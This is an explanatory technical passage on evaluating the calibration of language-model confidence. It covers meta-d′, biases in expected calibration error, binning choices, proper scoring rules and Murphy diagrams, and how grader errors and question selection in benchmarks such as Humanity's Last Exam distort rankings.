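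Meta-d′ removes this effect by working backwards. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* defines it as the $d'$ that an ideal judge with the same bias in its answers would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the agent actually gave. Dividing it by the agent's real $d'$ gives the M-ratio, also called metacognitive efficiency:

$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}.$$

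Suppose a model is right 84% of the time, giving it a $d'$ of 2, but its confidence separates right from wrong answers only as well as an ideal judge with a $d'$ of 1 would. Its M-ratio is 0.5. An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence captures all the evidence behind the answers. According to *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a ratio above 1 means that confidence draws on information beyond what drove the answer. This might happen when a model spots a mistake while rating its answer.

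The two models that always report a confidence of 1.0 both have a meta-d′ of 0, since their confidence never separates right answers from wrong ones. They therefore get the same M-ratio, in line with the view that they differ only in skill. Unlike reweighting, the M-ratio doesn't penalize an accurate model for being confident in some of its mistakes, because an ideal judge makes confident mistakes too. But it depends on how confidence is distributed between right and wrong answers, not on whether confidence matches the frequency of right answers. A model can have an M-ratio of 1 and still be overconfident by 30 points, so the M-ratio can't replace ECE for checking whether answers given with 0.8 confidence are right 80% of the time.

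In people, the M-ratio corrects for skill fairly well, but not completely. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* tested 17 measures and found that the traditional ones depended strongly on task performance, while the M-ratio depended on it only weakly. Subtracting $d'$ from meta-d′ instead of dividing by it worked poorly. *Measuring metacognitive performance* also found that subtraction worked poorly, and that the M-ratio has quite poor test-retest reliability with the usual number of trials, so one person's ratio can change a good deal from one session to the next. This should be less of a problem for models, which can answer thousands of questions.

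*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) argues for using meta-d′ on AI systems whenever possible, while acknowledging recent doubts about whether it is independent of skill and bias. The restriction to "whenever possible" is important because the method needs two kinds of item and normally distributed evidence, usually with equal variance for both kinds. Answering a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" doesn't involve telling two kinds of item apart, so there are no $H$ and $F$ from which to calculate $d'$.

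Dai and Wang reported metacognitive efficiency for six models as an M-ratio, but they calculated $d'$ from the models' confidence scores instead of their answers, by counting how often right and wrong answers received high confidence. Both halves of their ratio therefore measure confidence, so it doesn't remove differences in skill, which the standard M-ratio is meant to do. The most accurate of the six models had the highest ratio and the least accurate had the lowest. This problem has less effect on their comparisons of response scales within one model, because each model's accuracy stayed about the same across scales.

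*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Cacioli that applied the framework to four models on open-ended trivia questions and found that each model's efficiency varied substantially between subjects. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) now treats the M-ratio as undefined for open-ended questions and instead measures how much information confidence carries about correctness, which doesn't require assuming normal curves. Across 224,000 answers from four models, the most informative model scored 1.98 times as high as the least informative, and accuracy did not predict the order. Earlier versions of the paper reported that more accurate models were less efficient. That pattern disappeared when the answers were relabelled, because answer length had biased the original scoring program by different amounts for different models.

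## Whether rankings survive a change of metric or sample

Two models with equal accuracy on the same questions can swap places in a calibration ranking when the tester adds questions, moves the bin edges or switches from expected calibration error (ECE) to another metric. Leaderboards usually report one calibration figure per model, and readers can't tell from it how easily the order could change.

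### Measured error in a perfectly calibrated model

An ECE estimated from a limited number of answers is usually too high for a well-calibrated model. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model's 200 answers fall evenly into ten bins, 20 to a bin, with average confidences of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. In the bin at 0.75, 15 answers should be right, but by chance it may well be 13 or 17, a gap of 0.10. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so a lucky bin doesn't cancel out an unlucky one.

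In a bin with $n_b$ answers and average confidence $p$, luck alone produces an average gap of about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_b}}.$$

Over the ten bins this averages 0.07, although the model's true ECE is 0. With 2,000 answers it averages 0.02.

The bias also depends on how widely a model spreads its scores. A second calibrated model that gives every answer 0.9 has all its answers in one bin, so luck has much less effect on its measured ECE. A third model also gives every answer 0.9 but is right only 86% of the time, so its true ECE is 0.04.

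| Model | True ECE | Average measured ECE, 200 answers | Average measured ECE, 2,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, scores spread over ten bins | 0 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Calibrated, always 0.9 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| Always 0.9, right 86% of the time | 0.04 | 0.041 | 0.040 |

On 200 questions, the overconfident model will usually have a lower ECE than the calibrated model with widely spread scores, but 2,000 questions will usually be enough to rank them correctly.

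In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues demonstrated the bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated classifier with the same spread of scores as a real image classifier. They measured its calibration error on a million samples of 200 cases each, and the measured error was systematically well above zero. They also found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. When a bin's true gap is large, chance shrinks the measured gap about as often as it enlarges it, but when the true gap is zero, chance can only enlarge it. The bias therefore matters most for the models at the top of a calibration ranking.

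On a benchmark the size of *Humanity's Last Exam*, which has 2,500 questions, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an RMS calibration error of between 2 and 3 points by chance if its answers were spread evenly over ten bins. Chance can't explain the 31-point difference between the second- and third-placed models, but it could decide the order of two very well-calibrated models.

### Bins and smoothing

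Using fewer bins reduces the effect of luck, but it can also hide real errors. Suppose a model gives 0.51 to each of 50 true claims and 0.49 to each of 50 false ones. Ten equal bins have an edge at 0.5, so the true and false claims fall in separate bins and the ECE is 0.49. With five equal bins, all the claims fall in the bin from 0.4 to 0.6, where average confidence is 0.5 and half the claims are true, so the ECE is 0.

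Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins that gives the least bias grows with the sample size. It also depends on the model's scores and its true calibration, which the tester doesn't know. They recommend bins with equal numbers of cases instead of equal widths, together with one of two corrected estimators. The debiased estimator, from earlier work, estimates how much chance adds to the measured error in each bin and subtracts it. Their own estimator keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models, and theirs for miscalibrated ones.

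They also checked whether the choice of estimator affects which recalibration method is chosen. For each of ten image classifiers, they used a detailed statistical model of the data to identify the best of three methods. Choosing by standard ECE led to the same method for only three of the ten classifiers, while choosing by their estimator did so for seven.

The definition of the gap between confidence and accuracy also varies. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) compares each bin's accuracy with the bin's midpoint instead of its average confidence, and notes that both versions are common. The choice matters for language models because they often give round numbers, which often lie on the edges of bins. Suppose one model always gives 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, while another always gives 1.0 and is right 95% of the time. With bins of width 0.1, their ECEs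 are 0 and 0.05 using average confidence, but 0.05 and 0 using midpoints, which reverses their ranking. This happens because 0.9 is 0.05 away from the midpoint of either neighbouring bin, while the top bin's midpoint is 0.95, the second model's accuracy.

Large differences often survive a change of metric or sample. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) calculated ECE under five binning rules for a model's original scores and for two recalibrated versions. ECE ranged from 0.133 to 0.156 for the original scores, from 0.096 to 0.116 after isotonic regression, and from 0.065 to 0.091 after temperature scaling. The ranking was the same under all five rules. But the gap between the two recalibrated versions was 0.031 with five equal-width bins and only 0.014 with ten equal-mass bins, so the ranking of a closer pair might have changed.

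*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several confidence scores on the same 842 questions. The difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between two of them nearly vanished when the number of bins changed. With 15 bins, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, and a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, had 0.050. With ten bins, stated confidence had 0.033 and the probe had 0.034.

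SmoothECE avoids bin edges by replacing the bins with a bell-shaped curve (*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, 2026). To estimate the gap at a confidence of 0.8, it uses all the answers but gives most weight to those with scores near 0.8. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses SmoothECE because a small change in the scores makes only a small change in the result and the tester has no settings to choose. In the example with 0.51 and 0.49, smoothing over a range much wider than 0.02 would blend the true and false claims, so the error would be close to 0. Like ECE, though, a smoothed error averages absolute gaps, so luck still pushes it above zero.

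Binned and smoothed calibration errors don't always rank methods the same way. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) recalibrated an image classifier in several ways and tested each version on 40,000 images. Isotonic regression had a lower binned ECE than histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy in its bin (4.53 points versus 5.06), but a higher SmoothECE (4.48 versus 4.03).

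### Kernel calibration errors

Kernel methods avoid estimating the accuracy at each score. Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten (2022), in *Calibration Tests Beyond Classification*, start from the fact that if a model is calibrated, nobody could tell its real outcomes from artificial ones drawn at random using its own probabilities. Their measure is the distance between these two sets of data. For right and wrong answers, a simple choice of kernel gives, up to a constant factor, the estimate

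$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} K(c_i,c_j)\,(z_i-c_i)(z_j-c_j),$$

where $K$ is large when two scores are close together and small when they are far apart. If a model is overconfident around 0.8, two answers with scores near 0.8 will tend to miss in the same direction, and their product will be positive on average. If it is calibrated, positive and negative products cancel. The estimate therefore averages zero for a calibrated model and can be slightly negative on a particular sample.

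Widmann and colleagues use a kernel error to test whether a model is calibrated. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, point out that such tests may show every sophisticated model to be miscalibrated, while testers often want to know which model is less so. They object to comparing models by either ECE or this kernel error because both depend on how often a model uses each score.

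In their example, a model gives 0.3 to some cases and 0.6 to others, and half the cases are positive at both scores, so the scores are off by 0.2 and 0.1. If 90% of the cases get 0.3, the ECE is 0.19, and if only 10% do, it is 0.11, although each score is off by the same amount either way. Their conditional kernel calibration error (CKCE) compares two functions of the score, one for the actual outcomes at each score and one for the outcomes the score predicts. With the simplest kernels, the CKCE in this example is $2 \times 0.2^2 + 2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.10$, regardless of how many cases get each score.

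Moskvichev and Sejdinovic ranked three image classifiers and a dummy model that gave each of ten classes a 10% chance. On the full test set of 10,000 images, CKCE, ECE and the earlier kernel error all gave the same order. They then drew 1,000 random samples of 500 images each. The CKCE reproduced the full-set order in 700 of the samples, while the earlier kernel error gave a different order in nearly half. They also brightened or darkened 1,000 photographs by up to 50% and compared two classifiers on them. The CKCE always ranked the same classifier first, but the earlier kernel error did not.

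I doubt that the CKCE should replace ECE for every comparison. ECE gives more weight to errors in the scores a model gives often, and those errors matter more to someone who uses the model on a particular kind of question. The CKCE suits a tester who wants to compare what the scores mean, regardless of how often each model uses them. Its results still depend on difficulty, because harder questions can change how often answers scored at 0.9 are right. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic tested it on simulated data and image classifiers, but not on language models.

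### Intervals for the difference between two models

A paired bootstrap shows how much the difference between two models' scores could vary from one sample of questions to another. The tester draws questions at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. The tester then scores both models on the new set, records the difference and repeats the procedure, perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form a 95% interval. Using the same questions for both models keeps a draw of unusually hard questions from affecting only one of them. *Operadic consistency* (2026) gives such intervals, from 2,000 resamples, for paired differences in AUROC.

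Comparing two models' calibration requires confidence scores from both on the same questions. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) calculates accuracy from all responses, but ECE and AUROC only from those with a valid confidence score. If one model tends to omit the score on hard questions, its ECE will be based on an easier set of questions than the other model's. Using only questions where both models gave a score fixes the mismatch, but the comparison then doesn't cover the remaining questions.

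Bootstrapping increases the bias in ECE, because each resample adds its own sampling error to that of the original sample. For the calibrated model with 20 answers in each bin, the average ECE across resamples would be about 0.10, up from 0.07. In a comparison with the calibrated model that always gives 0.9, the interval for the difference in ECE may well exclude zero, even though both are perfectly calibrated.

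A simple way to check a difference in ECE is to simulate both models as if they were calibrated. The tester keeps each model's actual confidence scores but draws new labels, so that an answer with a score of 0.8 counts as right with probability 0.8, and then calculates ECE as usual. If two models have ECEs of 0.08 and 0.03, and their simulated ECEs average 0.07 and 0.02, the difference between them probably comes from their different spreads of scores.

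### Scores with few distinct values

Language models that state their confidence use very few numbers, and this affects more than ECE. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), Qwen3-32B classified 872 film reviews as positive or negative. It used only eight different confidence scores, and gave a score of exactly 0.95 for more than half of the reviews.

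They evaluated the scores with the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). To draw the curve, a tester rejects the least confident answers first and plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. A larger area is better. If every answer has a different score, the curve has a point for every possible share. With only eight distinct scores, the curve has large gaps, and the tester needs a rule for filling them. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines, while stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy constant until the next point.

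In the film reviews, rejecting 23.6% of the answers gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest, and the next available threshold rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%. Someone who needed 98% accuracy would have to reject 39.7%, because no threshold on the model's scores rejects a share between the two. Drawing a straight line between the two points would wrongly put the required share at slightly more than 23.6%.

This table shows how five ways of measuring Qwen's confidence compare under the two rules, averaged over four classification tasks.

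| Confidence score | AUARC, linear | Rank | AUARC, stepwise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across four runs | 0.808 | 1 | 0.683 | 5 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 2 | 0.713 | 4 |
| Stated confidence, two guesses | 0.757 | 3 | 0.731 | 2 |
| Average of four stated scores | 0.741 | 4 | 0.734 | 1 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 5 | 0.723 | 3 |

Agreement falls from first place to last, as it also did among four methods with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Token probability doesn't change because nearly every answer has a different score.

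Much of agreement's lead probably comes from the end of the curve, where accuracy is set to 100% by convention once every answer has been rejected. Suppose all four runs agree on 80% of the answers, of which 75% are right, and half of the remaining answers are right. The curve then has points at 0% rejected (70% accuracy), 20% rejected (75%) and 100% rejected (100%). Linear interpolation between these points gives an area of 0.845, while the stepwise area is 0.74. A score with many distinct values and an area of 0.80 under both rules would therefore rank below agreement with linear interpolation and above it with the stepwise rule. Rejecting some of the unanimous answers at random would leave accuracy at about 75%, so a user couldn't obtain the steady rise to 100% that linear interpolation assumes.

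Merdjanovska and colleagues therefore recommend stepwise interpolation. That is sound advice for this curve, but straight lines are correct for some others. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) plots the share of all answers that are both accepted and wrong. If a user accepts tied answers in random order, that share grows in a straight line on average. The same is true of the curve behind AUROC, for which *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* gives linear interpolation as the rule. It is equivalent to counting a tie as half. (Merdjanovska and colleagues describe stepwise interpolation as the default for AUROC. Taken literally, that would give forecaster F, whose scores are all tied, an AUROC of 0 instead of 0.50.)

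A comparison of areas under a curve also depends on where the calculation stops. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a study that reported an area of 0.311 for both a yes-or-no flag and a more detailed count. The original study didn't state how much of the curve it used. Both signals put the same 221 of 300 answers (73.7%) first, so equal areas would make sense if the original calculation stopped there. Over the full curve, the areas would generally differ because the count also ranks the other 79 answers, which the flag leaves tied.

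Merdjanovska and colleagues compare confidence scores for one model, but the same thing could happen between models that use different numbers of distinct scores. One remedy is to average the possible digits of a stated confidence, weighted by their token probabilities. For the film reviews, this turned eight distinct scores into 630, and a user who needed 98% accuracy had to reject only 28.1% of the answers. This method requires token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide.

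### The three parts of the Brier score

The Brier score is an average over individual answers, so it doesn't have ECE's bias, but it combines several properties in one number. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them. Group the claims by the score $c_k$ they received, let $o_k$ be the share of true claims in group $k$, and let $\bar{o}$ be the share of true claims overall. Then

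$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The calibration term is a squared version of ECE, and lower is better. Resolution measures how far each group's share of true claims differs from the overall share, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the claims and is largest when half of them are true.

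| Forecaster | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (0.5 on everything) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| G (0.9 or 0.1) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| G, with all scores squared | 0.0081 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.0981 |

G's only advantage over F is better resolution. Squaring G's scores makes its calibration worse but leaves its resolution unchanged, because claims that shared a score before squaring still share one afterward.

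Calibration and Brier score can also rank real scores in opposite orders, as in the results from *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* for its 842 questions, using ten bins.

| Confidence score | ECE | Calibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
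| Agreement across runs | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE but the worst Brier score, and agreement has the reverse. According to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, stated confidence kept its ECE low by staying near the overall accuracy of 28%. In nine of the ten test settings, it never rose above 0.50 after recalibration. Stated confidence was more like F, and agreement was more like G.

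Chidambaram and Ge show how a developer could exploit this. They took an image classifier with 85.14% accuracy, measured its average accuracy on 10,000 images, and used that one number as its confidence in every later answer. They compared the result with the original scores and with temperature scaling. (All figures except accuracy would normally be between 0 and 1 or a little above, and are multiplied by 100 here. Log loss, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule in which lower is better.)

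| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.14 | 9.42 | 22.73 | 65.35 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 21.95 | 56.83 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 85.14 | 0.18 | 27.51 | 144.66 |

Anyone who looked only at accuracy and ECE would choose the last version, which doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report only these two kinds of figure or give them the most weight. The *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard also pairs accuracy with a calibration error. Chidambaram and Ge recommend always reporting a proper score with the calibration error, and choosing a matching pair, such as the Brier score and its own calibration term.

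In their table, the constant-confidence version has a worse Brier score and log loss partly because the classifier has 1,000 options, and this version spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other 999. A language model that only gives a confidence in its own answer has no other options to spread probability over, so reporting a constant confidence would worsen its scores less. It would still lose all its resolution, which would also show in its AUROC.

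A proper score also isn't enough to rank models when each model rates its confidence in its own answers. A model that gets every answer wrong and gives each a confidence of 0 has a perfect Brier score. More generally, the uncertainty term in the Brier score depends on the model's accuracy, so it is 0.09 for a model that is right 90% of the time and 0.24 for one that is right 60% of the time. When both models rate the same claims, the uncertainty term is the same for both and doesn't affect the comparison.

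### When proper scoring rules disagree

If two forecasters assign different probabilities to the same claim, a strictly proper scoring rule gives each of them the better expected score by its own probability. For example, if G gives a claim 0.9 and F gives it 0.5, then by G's probability the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 for G and 0.25 for F. By F's probability, it is 0.25 for F and 0.41 for G. *Scoring Alternative Forecast Distributions* (Lad and Sanfilippo, 2018) proves this result for a form of log loss, and it follows for any strictly proper rule. So only the outcomes can show which forecaster is better, and the answer may still depend on the rule.

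If a forecaster gives a claim probability $c$ of being true, the log loss is $-\ln c$ when the claim is true and $-\ln(1-c)$ when it is false. Two more forecasters, L and M, judge 100 claims, of which 99 are true. L gives every claim a probability of 0.999999, and M gives each one 0.93.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L (always 0.999999) | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0.138 |
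| M (always 0.93) | 0.060 | 0.0135 | 0.098 |

L ranks above M by Brier score but below it by log loss. L's penalty for the false claim is almost exactly 1 under the Brier score, which is the maximum for any claim. Under log loss, which has no maximum, the penalty is 13.8, and it would have been infinite if L had given the claim a probability of 1.0.

Log loss is infinite when a model gives 100% confidence to a wrong answer. Some models often state 100% and are sometimes wrong when they do, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was in Dai and Wang's tests. A tester who wants to use log loss must therefore replace 1.0 with a lower number, and the choice of number affects the ranking. A wrong answer adds 4.6 to the total loss if the tester uses 0.99 and 13.8 if the tester uses 0.999999.

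### Comparing forecasters at every threshold

The disagreement between L and M is easier to understand in terms of decisions. Imagine an editor who publishes a claim if its confidence score is above a threshold $\theta$. Publishing a false claim costs $\theta$, and holding back a true one costs $1-\theta$. With a threshold of 0.9, a false claim in print is nine times as bad as a true claim left out. (This is the points scheme with a penalty for wrong answers again, where a penalty of 9 led to the same threshold.) The cost of one decision is

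$$S_\theta(c,z)=\begin{cases}\theta & \text{if } c>\theta \text{ and the claim is false,}\\ 1-\theta & \text{if } c\le\theta \text{ and the claim is true,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that proper scoring rules are mixtures of these costs. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, who extend the result to other kinds of forecast, trace the idea back to work from 1966. Choosing a rule means choosing how much weight $w(\theta)$ to give each threshold:

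$$S(c,z)=\int_0^1 S_\theta(c,z)\,w(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The Brier score gives every threshold $\theta$ the same weight, 2. The integral is $\int_0^c 2\theta\,d\theta = c^2$ for a false claim and $\int_c^1 2(1-\theta)\,d\theta = (1-c)^2$ for a true one, which are the usual squared errors. Log loss has the weight $1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$, which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 but about 101 at 0.99.

An editor with a threshold below 0.93 publishes everything from both L and M, so the two are equally good. Between 0.93 and 0.99, L is better because the editor would hold back all of M's claims, 99 of which are true. Above 0.99, M is better because even one false claim in 100 is too many, and the editor is best off publishing nothing.

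| Range of thresholds | Better forecaster | Lead in Brier score | Lead in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.93 | Neither | 0 | 0 |
| 0.93 to 0.99 | L | 0.0036 | 0.042 |
| 0.99 to 0.999999 | M | 0.0001 | 0.082 |

Both rules agree about who is better at each threshold. They differ in how much the strictest thresholds count.

Ehm and colleagues suggest plotting the average loss at every threshold, in a plot called a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster is at least as good under every proper scoring rule, so nobody has to choose a rule. This is the case for F and G.

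| Threshold | F's average cost | G's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| 0.70 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Each curve consists of straight segments that can change direction or jump only at scores the forecaster has used. A tester can therefore compare the curves at all thresholds by checking them on either side of those scores.

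Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg described a related comparison in 1983, for forecasters who are already calibrated. One forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone could produce the second one's forecasts by adding noise to the first one's, without knowing anything more about the claims. Suppose someone swaps G's scores of 0.9 and 0.1 at random in a quarter of cases. Of the claims now scored 0.9, $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 70\%$ are true, and of those now scored 0.1, 30% are. Changing these scores to 0.7 and 0.3 gives a new calibrated forecaster, P, which is less refined than G. Replacing all of P's scores with 0.5 gives F, which is less refined still. If two calibrated forecasters score the same claims, one is at least as refined as the other exactly when it does at least as well under every proper scoring rule.

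### When the curves cross

Many pairs of forecasters have no such order. For example, suppose a calibrated forecaster, R, gives a probability of 1.0 to 10% of the claims, 0 to another 10%, and 0.5 to the rest, while another forecaster, P, is moderately informative about every claim.

| Threshold | P's average cost | R's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
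| 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

P is better for thresholds between 0.375 and 0.625, and R is better outside that range, except at 0 and 1, where they are equal. Adding noise to P's forecasts could not produce R's, because P is never certain, and adding noise to R's could not produce P's, because R has no information about 80% of the claims. Both have an ECE of 0, and R has the slightly better Brier score (0.20 against 0.21), but a user who only wants to guess whether each claim is true would do better with P, which would be right 70% of the time against R's 60%.

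When two curves cross, neither forecaster is better for every user. A tester can still say where each one is better, for instance that R suits an editor who publishes only above a threshold of 0.7. If a program will use a single threshold, the better model is the one with the lower expected loss at that threshold. If users' thresholds vary, the tester can choose weights that reflect them, preferably before seeing the results, and state those weights with the ranking. If nothing is known about the thresholds, the Brier score is a reasonable choice, though its ranking also depends on a choice of weights, since it weights all thresholds equally.

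Curves can also cross by chance. Ehm and colleagues draw 95% bands around the difference between two curves to show where the difference is clearly above or below zero. The bands apply to each threshold separately, so we should expect some false alarms over a long range. In the comparison of L and M, M's advantage depends on a single false claim. If that claim had been true, L would have been at least as good at every threshold and better under both rules, with a log loss of 0.000001 against M's 0.073.

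## Different graders and different question sets

A calibration score compares a model's confidence with correctness labels, so it depends on the grader as well as the model. Two evaluators can apply the same formula to the same model and get different scores because their graders disagree about which answers are right, or because they asked different questions.

### Wrong labels

Suppose a grader gives the wrong label to a share $e$ of answers, at random. If a share $p$ of the answers at some confidence level are right, the share that the grader labels right is

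$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)\,e.$$

If 10% of labels are flipped, a calibrated model's answers at 0.95 confidence appear to be right $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 86\%$ of the time, so the model looks overconfident by 9 points. At 0.5 the errors cancel out. At 0.1 the apparent share of right answers rises to 18%, so the model looks underconfident. Forecaster G, who is calibrated and gives only 0.9 or 0.1, would get an ECE of 0.08 instead of 0. G's AUROC would also fall from 0.90 to 0.82, even though changing the scores without changing their order would not affect it.

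Even random grading errors can reverse a calibration ranking. Suppose two models are both right 95% of the time, but one always states 0.95 confidence and the other always states 0.86. Their true ECEs are 0 and 0.09. If a grader randomly flips 10% of the correctness labels, both models' measured accuracy falls to 86%, and their measured ECEs become 0.09 and 0.

A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. If the grader rejects a share $s$ of right answers and accepts a share $l$ of wrong ones, the true share of right answers is

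$$p = \frac{q-l}{1-s-l}.$$

But a grader's error rates may differ between models. Suppose models A and B always state 0.8 and are right 80% of the time, but B answers in long sentences and the grader rejects a tenth of its right answers. B now appears to be right 72% of the time and has an ECE of 0.08, while A's is still 0. A lenient grader can also hide overconfidence. If B always stated 0.86 and the grader accepted all of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, B's apparent accuracy would be $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.86$, and its overconfidence would disappear from the results. The bias towards certain answer lengths that distorted results in earlier versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* was an error of this kind.

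### A model as grader

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) compared graders in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*. They tested ten open models in six languages, partly on MMMLU, a translated multiple-choice exam. The models' average accuracy was 0.523 when a program checked the chosen letter against the answer key, and 0.658 when a language model graded the same responses. If a model were overconfident at every confidence level under both sets of labels, an accuracy increase of that size would lower its ECE by 13.5 points.

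The researchers also rated a sample of responses themselves. On MMMLU, they accepted 37.9% of the sample, while the model grader accepted 66.0%. This was partly because the researchers required a correct justification as well as the correct option. The exact-match program matched their judgment of the chosen option 98.1% of the time.

The same grader was too strict on questions with free-text answers. Its acceptance rate was 5.7 percentage points below the human raters' on questions about particular cultures, and 7.7 points below on trivia. On the cultural questions, the gap ranged from zero for answers requested in English or Korean to 14 points for Hindi, with about 50 responses per language. The grader was a retrained version of Qwen2.5-14B, one of the ten models under test, yet it underrated that model's free-text answers more than any other's. A tester therefore can't apply the same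 correction to all of a grader's labels, or assume that the grader favours related models.

Exact matching has its own weakness, because it scores answers against the key even when the key is wrong. Under exact matching, the models did 19.8 points better on English questions than on Hindi ones, compared with 3.8 points under the model grader. The human raters found major defects in as many as 10 of 24 Hindi items, such as fractions that had turned into dates, and in only 2 of 24 English ones. Yeom and colleagues therefore treat 19.8 points as an upper limit on the effect of the question's language.

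### Questions with several right answers

A grading rule must also specify what happens when more than one answer is right. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give the example of asking a model to name an over-the-counter headache drug. In 20 runs, it answers acetaminophen 6 times, ibuprofen 12 times and something wrong twice. The model is right 90% of the time, but measuring confidence by agreement across runs gives acetaminophen only 0.3. An answer key that listed only acetaminophen would also cut the model's measured accuracy to 30%.

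They wrote 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent.

| | One answer | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Agreement across runs | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |

On questions with one answer, average agreement is within 4 points of accuracy, while stated confidence is 47 points too high. On questions with six answers, agreement is 26 points too low and stated confidence is 31 points too high. An evaluator who used only single-answer questions would therefore see a much larger advantage for agreement than one who used only six-answer questions, where the advantage is small.

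The mix of questions also affects comparisons between models. From one right answer to six, agreement fell by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but by only 6 for the 8-billion one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model knows more of the right answers and alternates between them. (They use AUROC as their measure of calibration, so their "calibration" results can't be compared with another evaluator's ECE.)

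### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* prompts models to give an explanation before the answer and the confidence score. OpenAI's o3-mini then grades the answer and extracts the confidence score. Its instructions are to record 100 if the response contains no score.

Counting a missing confidence score as 100% can greatly change the calibration error. For example, a model might be right 20% of the time, state 20% confidence for nine answers in ten, and state none for the rest. The missing scores would then be 80 points too high, so the RMS calibration error would be $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.8^2} \approx 0.25$. An evaluator who left out those answers would report an error of 0.

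How questions are selected has a larger effect. Phan and colleagues tested each submission on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. A question that needed an exact answer could pass only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if at most one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts went on to human reviewers.

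This is selection on the outcome, as when a newspaper reviews forecasts only after storms, and it makes even a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to 500 submitted questions and gets 450 right, and gives 0.3 to another 500 and gets 150 right. Its calibration error is 0. The screen keeps only the 400 questions it got wrong, 50 at 0.9 and 350 at 0.3. If the model repeats its answers in the exam, its accuracy is 0% and its RMS error is

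$$\sqrt{\frac{50 \times 0.9^2 + 350 \times 0.3^2}{400}} \approx 0.42.$$

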